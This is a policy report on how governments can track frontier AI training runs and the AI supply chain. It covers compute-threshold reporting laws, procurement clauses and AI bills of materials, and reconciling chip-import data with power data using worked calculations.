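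| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; for frameworks and summaries, also revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use; incidents | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; the public for frameworks | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services; the public for frameworks | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
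| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with further criteria | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | None in the Act itself | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won for defying a correction order | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |

The quarterly rule would have been the most useful for tracking the supply chain, because it covered plans and hardware as well as models. Its trigger for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed. BIS would have heard about such a cluster up to six months before the developer had it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the executive order's lower trigger for genetic-sequence models, which was meant to catch narrow but dangerous models. The laws now in force have no equivalent trigger.

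California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require developers to announce training runs. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) reports that amendments brought the New York law close to California's. Both rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53 covers unreleased models in one respect. Large developers must send the state's emergency agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. It could alert California to a dangerous unreleased model, but the developer need not report how much compute it used to train the model or where it trained it.

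Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the states set different deadlines for incident reports and require developers to send them to different offices. California and New York both allow only 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. South Korea's threshold is so high that the Korean model A.X K1, trained with somewhere between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, falls far below it.

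### One training run under the EU duty

The EU duty is the only one in force that can notify a government of a model before its training ends. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed that threshold. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total training compute before the main run starts, since they allocate computing power well in advance. They may use either of the two formulas in the previous section if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

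Suppose a developer books 4,000 H100s for 60 days from 1 March. In February it estimates the compute for the main run, using the chip's 16-bit peak speed and 40% utilisation:

4,000 × 5,184,000 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer also plans to have another of its models write maths problems, and to train on the best tenth of them. Writing the problems it keeps takes 10²³ FLOP. Under the guidelines, the developer also counts the discarded problems, because it needs all of them to find the best ones, so this step adds 10²⁴ FLOP. This brings the forecast to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The developer does not have to notify anyone, but it has to keep monitoring the total.

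The main run ends on 29 April. On 11 May the developer approves another round of training that will use 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, raising the expected total to 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it has until 25 May to notify the Commission, whether or not the extra training has begun. If it had counted only the problems it kept, the total would have been 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, and it would not have notified the Commission.

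The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, here 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines do not require the location of the chips or the name of the cloud provider, although both details would help the Commission check the figure.

The developer can argue in the same notice that its model does not match the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast test scores. This developer would have a reasonable case, since the largest known training run used almost 50 times as much compute. It cannot use its safeguards as an argument, and it has to meet its obligations while the Commission decides. If it had failed to notify the Commission, the Commission could have classified the model as posing systemic risk anyway and fined the developer.

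Two features of the duty limit its value for tracking. The European Commission counts everything a developer builds on one main training run as one model, so a series of increasingly capable versions may produce only one notice. The duty also applies only to developers that place a model on the EU market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A laboratory could argue that neither condition covers a model used only to research its successor, which would exempt the kind of model that governments know least about.

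### How fixed thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The US government chose 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. At the slow rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP then would have needed 27 times less by October 2026:

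10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below even the EU threshold. At 40% utilisation, a developer would have needed about 32,500 H100s to train the model in 90 days in 2023, but three years later only about 1,200, roughly the size of the cluster that trained A.X K1.

At the fast rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 60³, or 216,000, to 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in two weeks. It is hard to believe that anyone could train a model beyond GPT-4's level with so little compute, so the fast rate probably does not hold for several years in a row or for every kind of ability. But even at the slow rate, a fixed threshold becomes a poor guide to danger within a few years.

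A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. The compute used for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so a developer that keeps pace goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months. The Commission will therefore receive notices about more models that are well behind the leaders, and each notice takes staff time.

Compute is becoming a less complete measure of ability as well. Training after the main run is the easiest part to fix, because a law can include it in the total, as the EU guidelines do. The other two developments are harder to deal with:

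- Models that spend longer on a question can give better answers. This extra work is inference, so none of the thresholds counts it. A developer could let a model work a hundred times longer on each problem without adding anything to its training compute. Barnett notes that dangerous levels of ability might require so much inference that only large clusters could supply it, in which case records from cloud providers would help.
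- Distillation lets a smaller model inherit some of the ability of a larger one. The EU guidelines leave out the compute that went into the larger model. A developer could spend 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP training on the answers of a model that itself took 5 × 10²⁶, and stay below the threshold. It would have to count the compute for generating the answers, unless the answers are public. If they came from a competitor's model, though, the developer may not know that model's size and could only guess.

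A high threshold can also miss models with weak safeguards. In October 2025 DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Keeping the trigger current

The simplest response is to change the threshold. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold itself and add other indicators, such as benchmark scores. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature every year from 2027. An earlier draft of the state's law would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California's method is slower, but it leaves the decision with elected lawmakers.

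Officials would still have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, which depends on its purpose. If they want to catch every model above a certain level of danger, they have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. A threshold meant to track only the few leading developers has to rise as those developers spend more on training runs, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

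Some laws therefore set thresholds for the company as well as the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve many of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares universities and small firms. But a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it has any customers. Spending on compute would be a better test. At the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic, $100 million buys about 51 million H100 hours, enough for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A company spending more than that would have to report on all its large models, whether or not it released them, and could not avoid this by keeping each run just below a threshold. A spending trigger would also need updating as compute gets cheaper, and a company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries.

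Capability tests most directly measure what governments care about. The Commission can already classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, and an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. However, tests cannot give advance notice of a training run, because the model does not exist yet. Governments therefore need both capability tests and compute or spending thresholds. A low threshold could require many developers to file a brief notice, and test results could then determine which of them have to do more.

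### Voluntary reports

In 2023 Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone drew up a plan for the British government to get this information without a law. Three leading laboratories had just promised it early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, argued that access to a finished model would not give officials enough warning, and proposed that laboratories also submit "training run reports". These would cover:

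- the compute and training time, the number and type of chips, and how the chips are connected
- the location and provider of the compute
- the model's intended uses and expected test scores
- every safety evaluation of the model, with its results and who took part

Laboratories would send the first version of the report at least a month before training, if possible. They would send fuller versions during training and at least a month before release. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot.

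This is far more than the EU notice contains, even though that notice is compulsory. Mulani and Whittlestone suspected that compulsion might reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. A company under a legal duty tends to have its lawyers decide the minimum it must report, while one that trusts a small team of officials may tell them about a plan that is still changing. They also worried that companies might run fewer safety tests if the results could be used against them. They suggested limiting how officials may use the reports, and perhaps giving companies some protection from liability.

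As another incentive, Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing what developers report about risks and safeguards, but only with other developers that report. Details of training runs and compute would go only to governments. The exchange might appeal to a developer that wants to know about an attack on a competitor's model, but it gives developers little reason to disclose their own largest training runs.

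The main weakness of voluntary reporting is that a company can stop when it has something to hide. It also puts careful developers at a disadvantage if their plans leak and competitors have reported nothing. Statistics become less reliable too, because a fall in reported training runs may only mean that one company has left the scheme. It would be sensible to require developers to report a few basic facts, such as the existence, size, location and dates of a training run, and to leave forecasts and early test results to voluntary exchange. The EU already does some of this in its guidelines, where it encourages informal cooperation during training and expects developers of the most advanced models to report proactively.

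### Proposals for independent assessment

SB 53 holds companies to their own safety commitments but has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Several American proposals since then would put independent assessors between developers and the government.

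The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require assessment by an independent third party, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. It would also block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which could end the reports that California now receives. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group objecting that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

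In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. It would also have laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To enforce the wait, a government would have to know when each laboratory finished such a model, so the rule would produce the record of unreleased models that is now missing.

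David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would write rules to suit themselves. The risk is real, since an established laboratory can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But the objection applies more strongly to the power to block training than to a duty to report it, and a high spending threshold would exempt most newcomers.

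In another criticism, this one from Europe, Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the EU had already made much of the September proposal law and that Amodei did not mention this. The EU has only partly enacted the proposal's call for independent assessment. Its law requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and allows the Commission to evaluate them too, but it does not place outside evaluators in laboratories.

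California is considering the same ideas. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, rules on mandatory independent verification and embedded auditors, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The state already has a law for government-approved auditors, but no laboratory has to use one, and the approval criteria are not due until May 2027. Legislators opened their new session in December with bills on independent oversight of developers and on self-improving AI, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

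Others would stay closer to the present laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislating further, but argues that California must strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The disagreement is largely about how much time officials have. Gathering evidence first makes sense if they have years to learn from the reports, but much less sense if the next generation of models will be released before the first auditors start work.

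### Checking a report

A regulator can start by comparing the declared training run with the developer's cloud bill. The developer in the earlier example declared a main run of 4,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.76 million chip-hours, so its bill should show at least that many. If the bill shows 9 million for the same period, the other 3.24 million may have gone to experiments or to serving customers. If they went to the same model, the main run used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer should have notified the Commission before the run began. The electricity check described earlier for data centres is less precise.

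These checks work best for a developer that rents a cluster for one purpose and are much weaker for the largest laboratories. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would supply about 3.8 billion H100 hours in three months, so the run would use less than 2% of it. A regulator could not find the run in quarterly bills. It would need the developer's job records, which list how many chips each task used and for how long. It could then compare a random sample of those records with the provider's logs. The 30% margin in the EU guidelines also means a small discrepancy does not prove a false report.

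The regulator should then check what the developer claims about the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate models itself. An implementing regulation of 20 July sets out how it can do this, including through a programming interface, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). If a developer says its model is too weak to pose a systemic risk, officials can run the developer's tests themselves and compare the scores. They would need to confirm they are testing the version in the report, which is difficult from outside the company. An evaluator inside the company could check this by comparing the model's files with the training records.

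Staffing limits how much of this the Commission can do. Stan reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few people, the office would do better to audit a few large reports thoroughly than to check every report superficially.

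A developer that reports nothing is the hardest case, because regulators have no declaration to check. They can use providers' lists of their largest customers to identify companies that ought to have reported. Insiders are the other main source, particularly for unreleased models. An employee who knows that a model exists can tell a regulator which records to ask for. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, as Mätzler notes, and SB 53 protects employees who come forward.

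## Using government purchasing to gather information

Governments can ask AI companies for information when buying from them, without passing a new law. A ministry that wants a chatbot can require every bidder to name the model behind it and the data centre where it runs. A bidder can legally refuse, but it won't get the contract. Whittlestone and Clark assumed in their 2021 proposal that governments would learn no more about companies than an ordinary customer does, but a customer as large as the US government can ask for much more.

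The company that signs the contract, called the prime contractor, seldom makes everything itself. It may use another company's model, running on a third company's chips. Governments therefore use flow-down clauses, which require the prime contractor to put the same duties into its contracts with suppliers, who do the same with theirs. If a supplier breaks the terms, the buyer can withhold payment or end the contract.

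Gathering information through purchasing can be quick. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the US government's purchasing, published the first draft of an AI clause on 6 March 2026 and made the final version mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. It used a "class deviation", an exception to its own regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA can rescind a deviation, so a statistical office should not assume that the clause will supply data for years.

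### A bill of materials for one chatbot

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of each component in a program, its maker and its version. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used software library, a company with good SBOMs can search them for affected products instead of inspecting every program. An ordinary SBOM describes language models poorly because it may list the model as one large file and leave out the training data and the parent model.

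In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which lists 50 items to record in addition to the usual ones for software. In July the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated the usual ones in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from more than a dozen countries co-signed. The G7 guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

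Suppose a city buys a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent and repairs. The supplier and the models in this example are fictional.

| Item | Entry | Place in the G7 list |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Heron Chat 2.1, by Alder Systems, with a hash of the weights file | Separate fields for name, version, producer and hash |
| Parent model | Tern-8B, an open-weight model from a foreign developer | Part of the model description |
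| Datasets | 40,000 past enquiries from tenants; Tern-8B's own training data unknown | Ten fields for each dataset |
| Software | The program that runs the model, a search index and 140 libraries | System components and infrastructure software, plus the ordinary SBOM |
| Hosting location | A cloud provider's building in Dublin | None |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia (eight H100s) | Link to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists |

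The hash is a short code calculated from the weights file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the city runs the model on its own servers, its staff can recalculate the hash and confirm that Alder delivered the version it named. They can't do this if Alder keeps the file and sells only access to the model.

The parent model is the most important thing for a tracking system to record, because outsiders didn't know Composer 2's parent when Anysphere released it. The G7 guidance includes the parent only as part of a general description, along with the model's capabilities and limitations, so one supplier might write "fine-tuned from Tern-8B" and another "builds on leading open models". A government should make the parent a separate field and have suppliers enter its identifier from the official model catalogue.

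Alder can describe the tenants' enquiries fully, including where they came from and whether they contain personal data. It probably knows little about how Tern-8B's developer trained the parent model, in which case "unknown" is a better answer than a guess. If that developer has published a summary under EU law, Alder can link to it. The software list is the easiest part because tools can generate much of it and security staff already know how to use it.

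The guidance has no field for hosting location. Suppliers are asked to describe how data flows through the system, including any outside services, which may reveal the cloud provider but not the building. The city would have to add a location field itself, ideally using the same building number that the operator gives in electricity surveys.

If the city of Alder pays its provider by the token, it may not know which chips it is using. Knowing the make of the chip also would not show how much computing the city is buying. Eight H100s running all year supply at most 70,080 chip-hours, and the city might use a small fraction of that. A buyer that wants to measure compute should ask its supplier for the number of chip-hours or tokens used each quarter. Suppliers often need these figures for billing anyway.

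Suppliers can deliver all this in either of two common file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and the G7 guidance refers to both. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added separate profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. A government that accepts both formats should check that converting a file from one to the other preserves the record of the parent model.

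### What American agencies ask for

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22, it told them to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single supplier and favour American AI. It also had the General Services Administration build an internal website where agencies can share contract language and prices. The site centralises purchasing advice but was not designed to hold supply-chain records.

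A second memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out an executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Agencies must obtain the supplier's acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a model, system or data card. These cards, in which developers summarize what they built and how it performs, can contain much of what a bill of materials would. However, developers do not write them in a common format, so officials cannot easily combine them.

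Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026 bars DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, with some exceptions. It also requires the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI suppliers and build them into its contracts. As with the Homeland Security ban on DeepSeek, contractors can comply with the ban only if they know which earlier models the ones they use were built from.

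The March draft of GSA's clause would have required contractors to disclose all the AI systems they used, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). The June draft covered only large language models. Contractors would have had 120 days to disclose all those models and the companies behind them, and 30 days from the award to disclose any changes made to comply with foreign rules, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains. The June draft also excluded trade secrets from the documentation that contractors must provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA received more than 75 comments and changed the clause considerably before October, so an agency should check the text in its own contract before relying on any of these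 disclosures.

The final clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot or similar product and the language model handles government data. The law firm Wiley sets out the main duties in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. They show compliance through flow-down terms, signed statements from subcontractors and records of their checks. They must also tell the agency within seven days about a change that materially increases a model's bias, weakens its safeguards or makes it less truthful. A new parent model would trigger this notice only if it had one of those effects.

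The clause does not cover AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. An agency that pays a consultancy for a report would not normally learn through the clause which model the consultancy used in writing it.

### Where flow-down stops

Many contractors have less power over their suppliers than the method assumes. Companies that sell to the government objected in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most of them only use or integrate someone else's model. A small integrator cannot make a large AI developer change its standard terms. The coalition said developers typically do not tell customers whether they have configured a model to comply with foreign rules, yet the June draft would have required contractors to certify this. It asked GSA not to hold contractors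 liable when a developer refuses to cooperate.

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that some developers may not know they are supporting a federal contract. Open-weight models are the extreme case. Alder could download Tern-8B without contacting its developer, so no contract would pass the duties on to the developer. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models in comments summarised by PSC (2026).

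GSA defined a subcontractor as a company that both supplies something for the contract and handles government data. By that definition, the developer of a downloaded model is not a subcontractor, because it never handles the data. Nvidia had argued during the consultation that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The definition is reasonable for a clause meant to protect data, but it leaves out one of the companies of most interest for tracking the supply chain. The prime contractor has to find out for itself where the model came from.

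GSA also exempts contractors from passing on the requirements about foreign control to suppliers of fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption does not cover models with only open weights. These include most of the Chinese models in American products, so contractors who use those Chinese models still have to consider their origin.

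It is too early to say how well suppliers comply. The clause has been mandatory for less than two months, and GSA planned not to add it to its Schedules, the standing contracts from which many agencies buy, until 6 November. Much of the evidence will be suppliers' own statements. The government has reserved the right to test models for bias, truthfulness and safety, but these tests are poorly suited to finding out who trained a model or where it runs.

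### Rules outside the United States

Since 2024 the United Kingdom has required central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions. The records follow one format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and appear on one website, a central collection that the American clause lacks. They name any outside supplier and describe the model and its data, so a department that buys a chatbot has to get this information from the seller. However, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025.

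The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation, as Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC, notes in a survey of such rules. The act's main duties apply from December 2027, so buyers will soon be able to ask for a document that suppliers must already have. The act requires only an ordinary SBOM, so buyers would still have to ask suppliers to list the parent model and datasets.

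### Public compute and the government's own data centres

Governments also give compute away. The American National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot since 2024, gives researchers time on computers from public agencies and private companies. EuroHPC, which runs the EU's public supercomputers, awards time on its machines and asks recipients for a final report. Operators already log the chip-hours each project uses. A government can require recipients to report other details as a condition of the grant, such as the size of any model they trained, its parent model and datasets, and whether they published the weights.

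These programmes can answer the question of the science ministry that was deciding whether to buy a cluster for universities. Applications show how many chip-hours researchers want, awards show how many they get, and the dates show how long they wait. Applicants may ask for more than they need if they expect a cut, so actual use should accompany the requests. The reports will rarely describe a leading model. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, even a project that had the whole machine for 30 days would perform:

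5,448 × 2,592,000 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is little more than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

A government's own data centres should be the easiest for it to count, but the American record is not encouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, checked how 24 large agencies followed the Office of Management and Budget's requirements for data centres. Its November 2026 report, *Federal Data Centers*, found that 21 agencies reported having data centres and none of them had fully met all five requirements. Ten fully met the requirement to monitor operations with automated tools, nine partly met it and two did not meet it at all. Nine agencies said they used such tools, but their documents did not always support this. This suggests that governments will also need to check what suppliers say about their models.

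The five requirements cover who makes decisions about data centres, how agencies monitor them, energy and water use, availability, and security. None concerns AI chips, so an agency could comply with all five without knowing how many H100s it owns.

Even these requirements lapsed when the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 expired on 1 October 2026. The act also required agencies to report on the sustainability of contractors' data centres, but they received no money to help them comply, according to Reader Supported News' *The US Government Is Letting a Key Data Center Regulation Expire*. GAO recommended that Congress renew the law or replace it with one that reflects changes such as agencies' growing use of AI. A new law could, at little expense, add the chip questions suggested earlier for electricity surveys and ask what share of the chips is in use.

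### Who and what purchasing misses

Governments can use purchasing to gather information only from companies that want public contracts. A developer that sells only to private customers, or a Chinese laboratory that gives its models away, loses no public contract by refusing to report. Even a willing supplier reports on the product it is selling, so an agency that buys access to a chatbot will not learn about the developer's next training run or the models it keeps for internal use. The agency could ask about these, but the less a question has to do with the purchase, the more likely the supplier is to refuse to answer or give up the contract.

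Some suppliers may still decline to sell to the government. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that the director of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements in GSA's final clause but said parts of it "could hamper technology companies from participating in the public sector marketplace". Industry groups have an interest in lighter terms, but small suppliers do have a problem. If a bill of materials took 60 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $6,000, which is 12% of a $50,000 contract and 0.06% of a $10 million one. A buyer could ask for only the six items in the chatbot example on small contracts and keep the full list for large ones.

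Suppliers will also disclose less if their answers can lose them the sale. The House chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts would have this effect, so contracts should define "parent model" precisely and penalise false answers.

A more basic weakness of the American rules is that they send the information to whichever agency signed the contract. The agencies' records cannot be added up without a shared format and identifiers. The government also lacks a shared view of what the records should cover. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an Atlantic Council paper, recommends that the government first settle which parts of the AI supply chain each of its programmes concerns, and that purchasing guidance address where models come from. A central database can also grow too large. GSA has kept adding fields to its inventory of federal buildings, and GAO's *Federal Real Property*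 (2026) recommends streamlining it.

A useful system would start with a few compulsory fields, have suppliers file them directly in one database, and have a small team follow up on missing entries. If someone found a backdoor in Tern-8B, an official could look up that same morning which public services run on it. If the records were in separate contract files, each agency would have to search its own and telephone Alder.

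## Combining the sources and checking the result

Import records, electricity surveys and company reports cover overlapping parts of the same supply chain, so a government can check them against one another. Suppose an invented country, Marland, makes no chips. Its customs service recorded imports of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2026, after subtracting re-exports. Its energy agency surveyed data-centre operators, and the operators of 40 sites reported that their AI equipment could draw a total of 110 MW of IT power.

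### Balancing chips against power

At 1,453 watts for each H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment, Marland's chips should need much more power than the operators reported:

100,000 × 1,453 W ≈ 145 MW

(145.3 MW − 110 MW) ÷ 1,453 W ≈ 24,000 H100s

Almost a quarter of the chips are unaccounted for. Uncertainty in converting chips to power can't explain the whole gap. An H100's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts, and Epoch AI adds between 0% and 35% for equipment outside the server, so the total could be between 1,275 and 1,721 watts per chip. Even at 1,275 watts, 110 MW would run only 86,000 chips, leaving 14,000 unaccounted for.

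| Possible explanation | Evidence in Marland | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators reported average power instead of capacity | 110 MW is 76% of 145 MW, and average use is typically 60–80% of capacity | Ask for the rated capacity |
| Chips are waiting for a building or a power connection | 15,000 arrived in the last quarter and 12,000 in the one before | Visit warehouses |
| Some of the chips are older A100s | 20,000 A100s would need 10.5 MW less than 20,000 H100s | Read the invoices |
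| The survey missed some sites | Unknown | Compare it with a second list |
| Customs counted a shipment twice | Unknown | Match importers with their subsidiaries |
| Smugglers took chips abroad | Unknown | Trace serial numbers |
| An operator is hiding a cluster | Unknown | Compare its report with the utility's meter readings |

Only the last two explanations involve wrongdoing. Delays in installing chips could explain anywhere from less than a third of the gap to all of it, because Epoch AI assumes that chips take between one and a half and six months to go from sale to use.

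Officials have to trace individual chips to tell smuggling from a late building project, because both leave the same number of megawatts missing from the electricity data. They can take a random sample of serial numbers from import invoices, ask each importer where those chips are, and send inspectors to read the numbers on the hardware. An importer can show an inspector a chip that is in a warehouse or at a site the survey missed, but not one that smugglers have taken abroad. The inspections are necessary because a smuggler can forge a sales contract.

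Suppose the operators confirm that they reported capacity, and the invoices list only H100s. Inspectors find 11,000 of the chips in warehouses, which leaves about 13,000 unaccounted for.

### Estimating the sites that nobody reported

Marland's utilities keep a register of large customers. It includes 30 AI sites, and 24 of these are also among the 40 in the energy agency's survey. Together the two lists contain 46 different sites. Officials can estimate how many are on neither list with a method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake:

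estimated sites = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The register includes 24 of the 40 surveyed sites, or 60%. If its 30 sites are also 60% of all the sites in the country, the total is 50. The two lists together cover 46 sites, so about four are on neither list.

This reasoning fails if a site on one list is more likely than others to be on the other. Large data centres are hard for anyone to miss, so they tend to be on both lists. They raise the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Marland's officials can reduce the error by making separate estimates for large and small sites:

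| IT power | In the survey | In the register | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW or more | 24 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Under 1 MW | 16 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Sum | 40 | 30 | 24 | 64 |

The total is now 64, so 18 sites are missing instead of four, and all of them are small. If small sites average 0.5 MW, the missing ones have 9 MW in total, enough for about 6,200 H100s. The six sites that are only in the register are also small, and their combined 3 MW could run another 2,100. The simpler estimate would have put the missing power at about 10 MW, from four sites of average size. The two figures are close only by chance, because the simpler estimate assumes far too few missing sites and makes each one far too big.

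The estimate for small sites depends on just four matches. With five matches it would have been 32 sites, and with three it would have been 53. Officials should publish that range along with the estimate.

The two lists also have to be independent. Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025), a list of groups of AI chips, is not independent of the organisation's data-centre database. Epoch AI used the clusters list to find data centres, including OpenAI's site in Abilene, so the two overlap partly because of how the database was built. The United States could have the same problem. It may soon have one list of data centres from its planned operator survey and another from the electricity companies' annual form. If officials use the form to decide which operators to survey, the survey will be more complete, but comparing the two lists will no longer show which data centres are missing from both.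 Officials should compare the lists before merging them.

The second list must also have a low enough size threshold. Marland's large sites average 4.25 MW, so a register with the PJM grid's 50 MW threshold would probably contain none of them.

### Matching names

Officials will undercount the sites on both lists if they don't recognise the same site under different names. In four of Marland's 24 matches, one list has the landlord's name and the other has the tenant's. If officials missed those four matches, the overlap would be 20 and the simple estimate would rise from 50 sites to 60.

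Records of who owns and uses a data centre can be confusing. Epoch AI describes Colossus 1 as xAI's data centre in its methodology, but its list of record-setting data centres names SpaceXAI, a later name for the same business, as the owner and Anthropic as the user. The list shows Anthropic as the user in September 2024, although Epoch AI says Anthropic only began renting from SpaceX in 2026. A government's database should therefore record when each owner and tenant started and stopped, and list their roles separately. For Abilene, a building permit might name Crusoe, a chip invoice might name Oracle, and a cloud contract might name OpenAI, and all three would be correct.

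Identification numbers are more reliable than names for matching company records. Most countries give companies a registration or tax number, and many financial regulators require a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that is unique worldwide. Officials can use these to link each subsidiary to its ultimate parent. A landlord and a tenant reporting on the same site will have different company numbers, so officials need to match their reports by address or electricity meter. Software can suggest likely matches, but someone should check the doubtful ones, because wrongly merging two companies is as damaging as failing to link two records of the same company.

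In Marland, this work reveals a double count. A trading company brought 3,000 chips into a free port, and its subsidiary declared them again when it took them out, so customs recorded 6,000 imports. Removing the 3,000 duplicates brings the country's total down to 97,000 chips.

### The finished account and its range

| Item | H100s |
|---|---|
| Imports recorded by customs | 100,000 |
| Counted twice | −3,000 |
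| In warehouses | −11,000 |
| At the 40 surveyed sites (110 MW) | −75,700 |
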